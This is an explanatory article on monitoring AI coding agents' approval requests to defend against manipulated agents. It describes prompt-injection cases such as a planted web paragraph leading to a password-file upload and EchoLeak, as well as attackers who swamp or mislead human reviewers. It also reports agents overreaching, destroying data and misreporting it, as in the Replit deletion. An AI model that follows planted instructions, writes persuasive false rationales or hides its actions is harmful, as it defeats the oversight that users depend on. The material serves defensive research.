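# Anomaly monitoring of AI agents' approval requests as a defence against manipulated agents

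## What is an approval request, and how can a manipulated agent misuse it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, editing files, opening web pages and sending messages. Agents often have to ask permission before taking some of these actions. Anomaly monitoring uses ordinary software or a second model to check these approval requests for any that do not fit the agent's usual behaviour, the user's task or a written policy. The aim is to stop harmful actions before they happen. This matters most when someone other than the user has gained influence over the agent, because the request may then be the last chance for anyone to refuse the action.

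OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, describes agents in terms of planning, memory and the use of tools. The model does the planning, but it needs the surrounding program to access a file or a network. It produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives the exact arguments, and the program reads that text and runs the tool. An approval request is a tool call that the program holds back until a person or an automated reviewer allows or denies it.

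A sandbox is a different kind of control, an enforced boundary inside which the agent may act without asking. In course slides from UT Austin, the sandbox determines "What can it touch?", with the operating system limiting access to files and the network even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. The approval rules determine "When must it ask?"

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that crashes on start-up. The agent looks up the error message and opens a web page about it. Someone has planted a paragraph on that page telling AI agents to send the project's password file to an outside address for checking. The agent treats this instruction as part of its job and proposes the upload.

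At this point nothing has left the computer. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the proposed call passes through a series of checks. Hooks, which are small programs that let a developer or employer add their own checks, run early on. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a hook can deny the call or pass it on. A hook that returns "allow" does not exempt the call from the permission rules. The program checks these rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies the first that matches. Anthropic's user documentation adds that the program, not the model, enforces the rules. This is an important limit on a manipulated agent, because text on a web page that changes what the model proposes still cannot change what the program permits.

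If an "ask" rule matches the upload, the call becomes an approval request. The developer sees the command, including the file and the destination, and approves or denies it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a Claude Code setting that hands this decision to a reviewer model. The command runs once it is approved. After a denial, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and can look for another way to do the job.

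Even then, the sandbox still applies if the developer has switched one on. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the core of the operating system enforces it on shell commands and every process they start. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which is restricted only by the permission rules. In the example, a sandbox that blocks unknown addresses would stop the upload even if the developer had approved it without looking.

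Even with a good sandbox, approval requests are still needed for actions that must reach outside it. Anthropic notes that somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Repair work often needs both, if only to download a missing package.

Many tool calls never become approval requests. In auto mode, an agent needs no approval to read or search files, or to edit files inside the project folder, where the developer can review changes later through version control. The reviewer model checks the rest, including shell commands, web fetches and changes outside the project. A developer who is tired of prompts may also have approved every shell command in advance, in which case the agent would send the password file without asking anyone. Anthropic suspends such blanket permissions when a user enters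 auto mode, because otherwise the commands most able to do damage would never reach the reviewer model. The company concedes that its list of these permissions is bound to be incomplete. A monitor of approval requests can catch only what reaches it, so its usefulness depends largely on these settings.

### Four causes of a dangerous request

The password upload is a case of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OWASP traces the weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions. The developer's request and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text, and no reliable mark shows which text carries authority. An attacker can plant instructions in many places. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists bug reports, proposed code changes, readme files, software dependencies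 and changelogs among the things a coding agent takes in, often while it has the developer's full access rights.

Those access rights limit how much older defences help. A manipulated agent is what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program tricked into acting by someone with less authority than it has. The agent's credentials are genuine, so an identity check won't reveal the problem. Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates this in *Agentic Security* with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments out of the organisation. The user clicks on nothing, and nobody has the chance to refuse the transfer, which an approval step is meant to provide.

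Anthropic names three other reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. The first is overeager help, where the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. The cases the company quotes from its internal incident log are of this kind. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a code base, from a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. The second reason is an honest mistake, where the agent has its facts wrong. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test copy and so misjudge how far the damage will spread. The third is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it was not then seeing this in practice, though it tests each model for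 it before release.

Any of the four could explain the password upload. An overeager agent might send the file to an online checking service because the crash looks like a fault in the settings. A mistaken one might take the outside address for the company's own test server. The held call contains the same command, file and destination each time, so a monitor that inspects the call receives the same request. Anthropic therefore blocks the action whatever produced it. In a similar example from Anthropic, a file tells the agent to post the project's secret settings to a web address. The reviewer model never receives that file, but it can still refuse the upload because nothing the user asked for requires it.

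This helps the defender, who can stop the agent without diagnosing it. But a monitor may not catch all four kinds equally often. Anthropic tuned its reviewer model to overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had examples of those from internal testing. Nobody had designed those requests to get past a reviewer, but an attacker can do so and has good reason to make a request look like ordinary work.

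The cause of an incident can stay in dispute even when investigators have time and the full record. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database and then gave misleading reports about it. OWASP's threat catalogue attributes the deletion to a hallucinated database, poor separation between test and production systems, and tools that ran without a sandbox. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites the same event as an example of a rogue agent, under the heading of misalignment and concealment. A monitor that has to answer before the command runs has much less information, which is another reason for it to judge the action and leave the motive for later.

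### Where a monitor can sit

A defender can also check what the agent reads before it makes a request. Claude Code's auto mode uses a probe to scan web pages, files and command output before they reach the agent. When a passage looks like an attempt at hijacking, the probe attaches a warning to distrust the passage and return to what the user asked for. In the example, this could stop the agent from following the planted paragraph and proposing the upload. However, the probe has to recognise hostile text, which can be written in endless ways. The agent may also follow the paragraph despite the warning.

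OWASP recommends that operators log every tool call, both to detect anomalies and to reconstruct incidents, and that they sign the records cryptographically so that nobody can alter them undetected. Someone reviewing the log after the agent has acted has time to compare one action with hundreds of others. But by then the passwords have leaked, and the operator can only change them and find out what else the agent did.

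Approval monitoring falls in between and checks what the agent asks to do. The monitor checks a concrete action instead of a suspicious paragraph, and a refusal still prevents the harm. This slows the agent down, since it waits for every answer.

These positions are compatible. Anthropic argues that the protections from its probe and its reviewer model compound, because planted instructions would have to escape the probe and then steer the agent into a call that the reviewer model, which does not receive them, independently classifies as safe and in line with the user's wishes. The design makes this plausible, but the company gives no measured success rate for the two together, and an injection that leads to an ordinary-looking request would weaken both defences at once.

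### Misusing the person who approves

If the reviewer is a person, a manipulated agent can also exploit the reviewer's attention and trust. OWASP's threat catalogue lists the attack on attention as T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". Attackers bury people in requests for intervention, or give them decisions too complex to understand under time pressure. According to OWASP, this leads to rushed approvals and reduced scrutiny, and the danger is greatest where many agents work at once, because there are then more requests than the available people can read. The same entry also describes attackers who tamper with the approval screen to hide important information, or who undermine people's trust until they no longer know which decisions to believe.

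In the running example, the upload might be one more prompt in a long afternoon of harmless ones. Approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as requests accumulate, sets in during normal work, so an attacker can exploit it without having to cause it. OWASP supports T10 with scenarios rather than measured cases, so the entry explains how such an attack would work but not how often one happens.

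A later list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, gives trust its own entry, ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". OWASP (2025) published the list in December 2025 with the help of more than 100 specialists. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a commentary by a member of the list's review board, quotes the entry's definition, which covers adversaries and "misaligned designs" that exploit people's trust to influence their decisions, extract sensitive information or steer outcomes for malicious purposes. The commentary notes that ASI09 is unusual among the ten because a human performs the final act. The agent makes that act seem reasonable, and the commentary gives the example of fabricated rationales that conceal malicious logic.

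Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the Top 10, gives the example of a supplier payment. An assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but a false entry planted in its memory has shaped that verification. A finance employee then approves a fraudulent transfer. The password upload could come with a similar note, in which the agent claims that an outside service must validate the settings before the repair can finish. The developer may approve it because they want the repair finished and the note sounds technical. In their launch statement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that polished explanations have already misled operators into approving harmful actions. They cite named incidents, such as EchoLeak and the Replit deletion, for several other entries in the Top 10, but none for this one.

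In Resilient Cyber's summary, the remedies for ASI09 include explicit confirmation, but more confirmation prompts add to the overload that T10 describes. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to an open-source agent, treats both unconfirmed sensitive actions and consent fatigue from too many confirmations as forms of trust exploitation.

To counter T10, OWASP recommends that systems handle low-risk decisions automatically and prioritise what it calls "high-risk anomalies" for human review. It also advises ranking the queue by risk, capping the number of notifications, spreading reviews across several people, and flagging cases where a reviewer denies something and later approves it under suspicious conditions. Another recommendation is to provide short AI-written explanations to help reviewers decide faster. This could worsen the problem described in ASI09, because a summary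 that repeats the agent's own account of why the upload is necessary makes the attacker's argument easier to read. A summary based only on the tool call, including the file and the destination, would be safer.

Rationing also gives the monitor a great deal of power, because it now decides which requests a person ever sees. If it ranks the password upload as routine, the developer never gets the chance to refuse, and if it ranks too much as dangerous, the flood of prompts returns. Four terms describe how well a monitor does this sorting:

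- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags.
- Recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches; the rest is its miss rate, or false negative rate.
- The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

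## How reliably do people catch a bad request?

A person who answers approval requests has a recall and a false positive rate, just as a program does. Ordinary use does not reveal them, because nobody knows how many approved requests were harmful. To measure a person's recall, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many the person refuses.

Anthropic tested how reliably people catch a dangerous request before it made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) briefly describes the test and gives the main figures. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester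 approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, in which a reviewer model decides, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases, the model blocked a command that the tester had approved. Testers blocked 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the model allowed. This means that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked the remaining 110.

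Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random.

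An engineer guarding a live system might catch more or less than 13.6% of bad commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously bad and came without an attacker's explanation. The company that ran the comparison also sells the product that won. Its post gives no false positive rate for either side of this experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Still, people working on their own projects would need a recall more than six times as high to match the model's.

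In a blog commentary with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that the model still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent did something the user had not explicitly asked for that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages are also far higher than they would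 be for sessions in general, because only flagged sessions were graded.

### What approval statistics prove

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many people approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how reliably people catch bad requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Fatigue can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is a program. The same reviewer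 denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from good or bad reviewing, since it does not show whether the other 3% were the harmful requests.

The comparison with plans helps a little, because it shows that people are willing to refuse the agent something. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

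Standing permissions are better evidence that people have given up on reviewing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing all Python programs is nearly as broad as allowing all shell commands, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as easily. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with such broad permissions is either just under half or about a quarter. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches off permission prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

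Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit of approving commands in advance inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts Codex with its protections off. People who do this catch none of the bad requests they have approved in advance, however carefully they read the rest.

### Rules written in advance

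Narrower rules might work better, particularly if people write them before the work starts and in terms they understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who do not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, travelling to an airport and dealing with the aftermath of the trip. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The assistant overreached without anyone manipulating it.

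Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions, let 8 run and passed the other 10 to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

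| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

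The main reason is that most rules left the decision to the participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as ordinary prompts, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and "never" rules blocked the other 31. Participants had therefore personally approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

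This explains why the rules added little, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. They approved each of the 7 overreach actions more often than either of the other groups. Selection may account for some of this, since the strictest participants wrote "never" rules, which blocked the action without showing them a prompt. It cannot account for all of it, because even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of overreach actions ran in the rules group, against 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who write an "ask" rule feel they have already taken a precaution, but Yan's data cannot identify the cause.

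Yan describes the problem as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. All the requests for private data in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Those who avoided "never" had some reason to be cautious, because they could not know in advance what would happen that day, and "never" rules in the other categories blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

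The automated design is more directly relevant to monitoring. The model caught all 7 overreach actions in this small set and passed them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action in the same plain words as in the other two designs, so people had little extra reason to refuse an action that the model had held back.

Some of these approvals were not mistakes. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who agrees to $12 of travel insurance may want it. Yan counts both as overreach because the task did not include them. The study used a single scripted session with no real money or data at stake. A late round of recruitment added people only to the rules group, although the result held in the original randomised sample.

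People who had to review every action still blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Their task was probably much easier. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved overreach, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. They also had nothing else to do. A developer in the middle of a project has few of these advantages.

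### Why prompts are hard to judge

Even someone who reads every prompt may not learn what an approval will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some reports are in both groups).

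Bad requests are hard to catch because a prompt shows a command but not its effects. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust, can run a script from a malicious dependency that reads the user's private login key. With long commands, the prompt shows too much. When a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, the prompt showed a chain of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The approval options included never asking again about that editing command.

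Few people write about a prompt that worked, so public reports overrepresent failures and the study cannot show how often prompts mislead. It does show that in some of these cases, paying more attention would not have been enough. Zhong and colleagues propose holding back an agent's file changes until the user has seen their actual effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test of approval screens that show consequences.

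Software practitioners have sensible rules of thumb for judging permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds said they are less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task. These are good cues for catching a manipulated agent, but a request to run `python3 setup.py` would trigger none of them in a project that needs installing.

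The same survey suggests that many people do not read requests closely. While 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because these are self-reports. One interviewee who reads the requests called it "exhausting". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast assistant. A third noticed the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval is poor evidence of what a user wants, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. A monitor that treats past approvals as examples of acceptable behaviour would learn from these approvals too.

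### Noticing that an agent has turned

People look harder once something visibly breaks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the defects that caused a visible failure but often missed the others, while remaining confident in their work. A user in an earlier round of interviews said that with the end goal in view, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". An agent that repairs the user's program and also sends out the password file likewise produces no visible failure.

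Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied agents that were actually compromised. They had 303 people do ordinary tasks with an AI assistant, such as choosing between job candidates or answering email, and attacked the assistant in each task. In one task, a hidden note in a CV skewed the ranking of candidates. In another, a coding assistant recommended a malicious software package. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

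With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious raised it to 25%. Fewer could say what was wrong: 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. None of them noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of general users, though the groups were small. The paper gives two conflicting sets of sizes for its three warning groups, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

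These figures measure suspicion and cannot be converted into a rate of wrongly approved requests. The interrupting alert helped most where people could check the output easily. The share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for an email task that required detailed checking. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the system more after the alert, because they took it as proof that somebody was looking after security.

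### How agent design wears down oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame much of this on the design of agent systems. In their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to get the task done and guard against harm at the same time, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they do not easily switch to slow analysis when one unusual request appears among many ordinary ones.

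Over longer periods, they expect people to lose the skills that oversight needs. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared to step in when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers use approvals as a training signal, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success. Training may then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later reviewers' judgement worse.

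The evidence for these steps is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about attention within a session. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about skill loss over months largely on research into other uses of AI and automation, and they present the feedback loop as a risk not yet demonstrated in approval systems.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives them some support, since familiarity was the main factor that made practitioners less careful with requests. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that reading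 them uses attention that is already running out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who did little monitoring in real time and whose most visible oversight was a review of the finished work.

Their remedies include grouping related actions into one review, having software check whatever does not need judgement, and giving reviewers breaks. They also suggest planting known errors, or "canaries", to test whether a reviewer is still paying attention. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary, and an employer could use the same method to measure what share of bad requests its staff catch in real working conditions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against the reviewers the tests were meant to help.

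### What this leaves for a monitor

A monitor can replace the person, or it can choose which requests the person sees.

Anthropic's data strongly support replacing the human reviewer with a model. If testers' refusals had also blocked commands that the model allowed, the number blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943. But those testers were answering every prompt, and someone who saw only the doubtful ones might do better. Removing the reviewer also leaves nobody to question what the model allows. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

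Selecting which requests reach a person can greatly reduce interruptions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but only 3 did with the automated reviewer. Fatigue should matter much less at that rate, but Bainbridge's irony still applies, because the remaining requests are the difficult ones and reach a person who has seen little of the work. The approvals in Yan's automated group also show that a person may still approve a bad request passed to them. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a flagged request should interrupt the user and give them something quick to check, such as the destination of an upload.

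For the most serious actions, a designer may prefer not to offer an approval button. Anthropic designed its reviewer model never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

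## What makes an approval request anomalous?

A monitor that refuses some requests, or passes them to a person, needs something to compare them with. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of statistical and machine-learning methods, defines anomalies as patterns that do not fit a "well defined notion of normal behavior". An agent's approval request can depart from at least three such notions: the agent's usual behaviour, what the user authorised, and a written policy. The password upload probably departs from all three, which makes it an easy case, but many requests depart from only one.

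In computer security, the policy check is traditionally called misuse detection. The defender lists forbidden behaviour and allows everything else. Agent monitors often combine misuse detection with the other two.

### What a monitor compares a request with

To judge how rare a request is, a monitor needs a record of the agent's earlier requests to check for similar ones. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes an agent that directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It normally looks up the symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then picks a department. The paper's monitor flags a run if the agent calls its tools in an order that does not match past runs. It also flags a run if the steps do not make sense together, for example if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

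The monitor needs only the tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order, which a company can record at the gateway between the agent and its tools without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. However the monitor computes rarity, it measures only how a request compares with the agent's past behaviour, which doesn't establish what the user wants now.

A test for task mismatch checks a request against what the user authorised. It requires the user's own messages, the steps so far and the exact action. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for an action that fits the task. The agent must take it to serve the user's instruction and not someone else's. It must not have unauthorised or undesired consequences. And it must be reasonable to see it as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly. An inefficient or failed action can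 still meet these conditions.

An action can also help with the task and still exceed what the user authorised. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to fix a full disk. Deleting the production database would free space, but the user did not authorise that. Anthropic therefore instructs its reviewer model to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

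This rule would stop almost everything if applied literally, because users rarely spell out every step. *AgentTracer* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, allows supporting steps. If a file is missing, the agent may search a folder it already has permission to use, or ask the user where the file is. If the user tells the agent to follow a document containing an instruction to read a spreadsheet, the agent may use the spreadsheet as data but may not take new tasks from it.

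People can apply such a standard fairly consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 actions for Ning and colleagues, and their agreement reached 0.84, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, 562 of the 1,000 misaligned actions followed malicious instructions, and those are probably easier to recognise than actions where a helpful agent goes slightly too far.

For the policy test, a monitor checks whether a written rule prohibits the action. It needs both the rule and the facts the rule applies to, and the request may not contain those facts. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent shares three files with ordinary names. One of them, which the personnel department had put there temporarily, contains pay guidance that only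 managers and that department may read. Sharing it broke the company's rules, even though the user asked for the transfer and no attacker was involved.

Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 violations of this general kind, where nothing in the tool outputs showed that a rule applied. Each model committed 54 to 59 of them. A checker with access to the company's records about people and documents judged 93% of all runs correctly, including harmless ones, compared with 69% for a checker that looked only at content. Wu and Gong designed both the better checker and the test, so 93% is a best case. Still, the gap shows how much a policy check depends on information outside the request.

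### Cases where the references disagree

Suppose a developer tells an agent to deploy a new service to production for the first time. A monitor that relied on rarity would flag the agent's approval request because the agent has never made one like it, even though the developer asked for exactly this action.

Whether a policy permits the deployment depends on how much weight it gives the user's wishes. Claude Code's default rules block production deployments unless the user has specifically asked for one. Anthropic calls such a rule a "soft deny". A "hard deny", such as the built-in rule against sending private data outside, applies whatever the user wants. A general request does not override a soft deny. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. OpenAI similarly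 lets its reviewer approve low-risk actions automatically and high-risk ones only with enough authorisation from the user.

Suppose an agent emails financial files, including confidential salary files, to the company's accountant every Friday. This week the user tells it to send only the totals, but the agent asks to send the salary file as well. The tool, the recipient and the type of file match dozens of earlier requests. A monitor that flagged only rare requests would miss this one, even though the user has just ruled it out. In a version from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that is harder to detect, the forbidden data is in a file with an unremarkable name, so a monitor could detect the problem only from the earlier steps.

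Task mismatch can also be harmless. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions that Ning and colleagues collected, 228 were merely irrelevant, such as opening an unrelated application. A monitor is supposed to protect the user's attention, and interrupting the user for each of these actions would waste it.

Anthropic tested a version of its reviewer model that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. Of the versions tested, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

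### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

A request can be unusual in several ways. Chandola and colleagues divide anomalies into three types and illustrate two of them with credit card spending.

A point anomaly is a single data point that stands out from the rest, like a payment far above anything the cardholder normally spends. The password upload would be a point anomaly if no agent in the company had ever sent anything to that address.

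A contextual anomaly is unusual only because of the context in which it occurs. Spending $1,000 in a week may be normal for someone at Christmas but anomalous in July. For an agent, the context can be the user's task. A request to export the customer list is ordinary when the task is to prepare a mailing but anomalous when the task is to fix a crash. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor can tell them apart only if it records the task with each request.

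This makes rarity a better guide to whether a request is authorised, but a rare request may still be authorised. For example, a monitor may learn that agents repairing crashes hardly ever export customer lists, but the developer may have asked for an export because the program crashes only with real data.

A collective anomaly is a group of events that is unusual together, even if each event is normal alone. The survey's example is an attack on a computer in which the intruder exploits a memory fault, logs in remotely and copies data out. An agent might read a settings file, compress the project folder and then ask to upload the archive to the team's usual storage. The upload request is routine on its own but may be anomalous as the last step of that series. A cumulative violation also depends on earlier steps, but it breaches the user's instructions and need not be statistically unusual.

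Chandola and colleagues observed in 2009 that most detection research dealt with simple anomalies, although the interesting ones in most applications were complex. Anomalies among an agent's requests are also likely to be complex, because the requests belong to tasks and build on one another.

### Why task mismatch matters most for manipulation

A manipulated agent is working for someone other than the user, so the most useful check is to compare its request with what the user authorised. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) says that prompt injection through outside content occurs when an agent follows an instruction from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The definition requires both conditions because agents often have good reason to follow text written by strangers. For example, if the user tells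 an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F serves the task even though a stranger wrote it. But if the user asks for a summary of customer emails and one of them contains an instruction to send all customer data to an outside address, following that instruction would meet both conditions.

Checking the source is difficult because a monitor would have to work out which of the many texts available to the agent led to the action. Siu and colleagues treat this as an ideal that real defences can only approximate. Checking the task is also approximate, but a monitor can often do it with just the user's messages and the proposed call.

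Their definition does not depend on rarity, which is weak evidence of manipulation. Many harmless requests are rare because people use agents for new projects, which change what the agents normally do. Harmful requests can be common, particularly if an agent has been overreaching for weeks and the record of normal behaviour includes those requests. Chandola and colleagues also point out that adversaries adapt to make their actions appear normal. Someone who plants instructions may be able to make a request resemble the agent's earlier ones, but this does not change what the user asked for.

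Rarity is still useful for choosing which requests to check more closely, especially when the user's instructions are too vague to show whether a request is appropriate. A written policy helps most where the harm is serious and easy to describe. For example, a rule against sending passwords outside the company blocks an upload containing them even if the attacker has made it seem necessary for a repair. But as Ning and colleagues argue, nobody can list every problematic action in advance.

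The task test can fail when an attacker changes one detail of an action the user wanted. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe page tells it to use a particular payment method. The purchase serves the task, but the attacker chose the payment method. Siu and colleagues call this a violation in their discussion, but their formal definition would count it as secure, because it allows instructions from any source as long as the action serves the task.

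*AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defence that separately checks whether the policy permits the tool, whether the purpose fits the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If an attacker keeps the email tool but substitutes another recipient, the request fails the last check. The payment example might still pass, because the user never specified a payment method for the monitor to check against.

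### Observable signs and their innocent explanations

Some features of a request can alert a monitor before it has determined whether the user authorised the action. All of them also occur in innocent work, so none proves manipulation by itself.

A new destination is the most obvious sign in the password example, but new destinations are also common in ordinary work. An agent may need to download a package from an unfamiliar site or send a file to a new supplier. By default, Anthropic's reviewer model trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories configured when the session started. A repository that the agent adds later stays untrusted, so a manipulated agent cannot make a destination acceptable by adding it first. An organisation's own storage also counts as external until someone lists it. Anthropic advises organisations to begin by listing their code-hosting accounts and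 main internal services, because this removes the most common false alarms.

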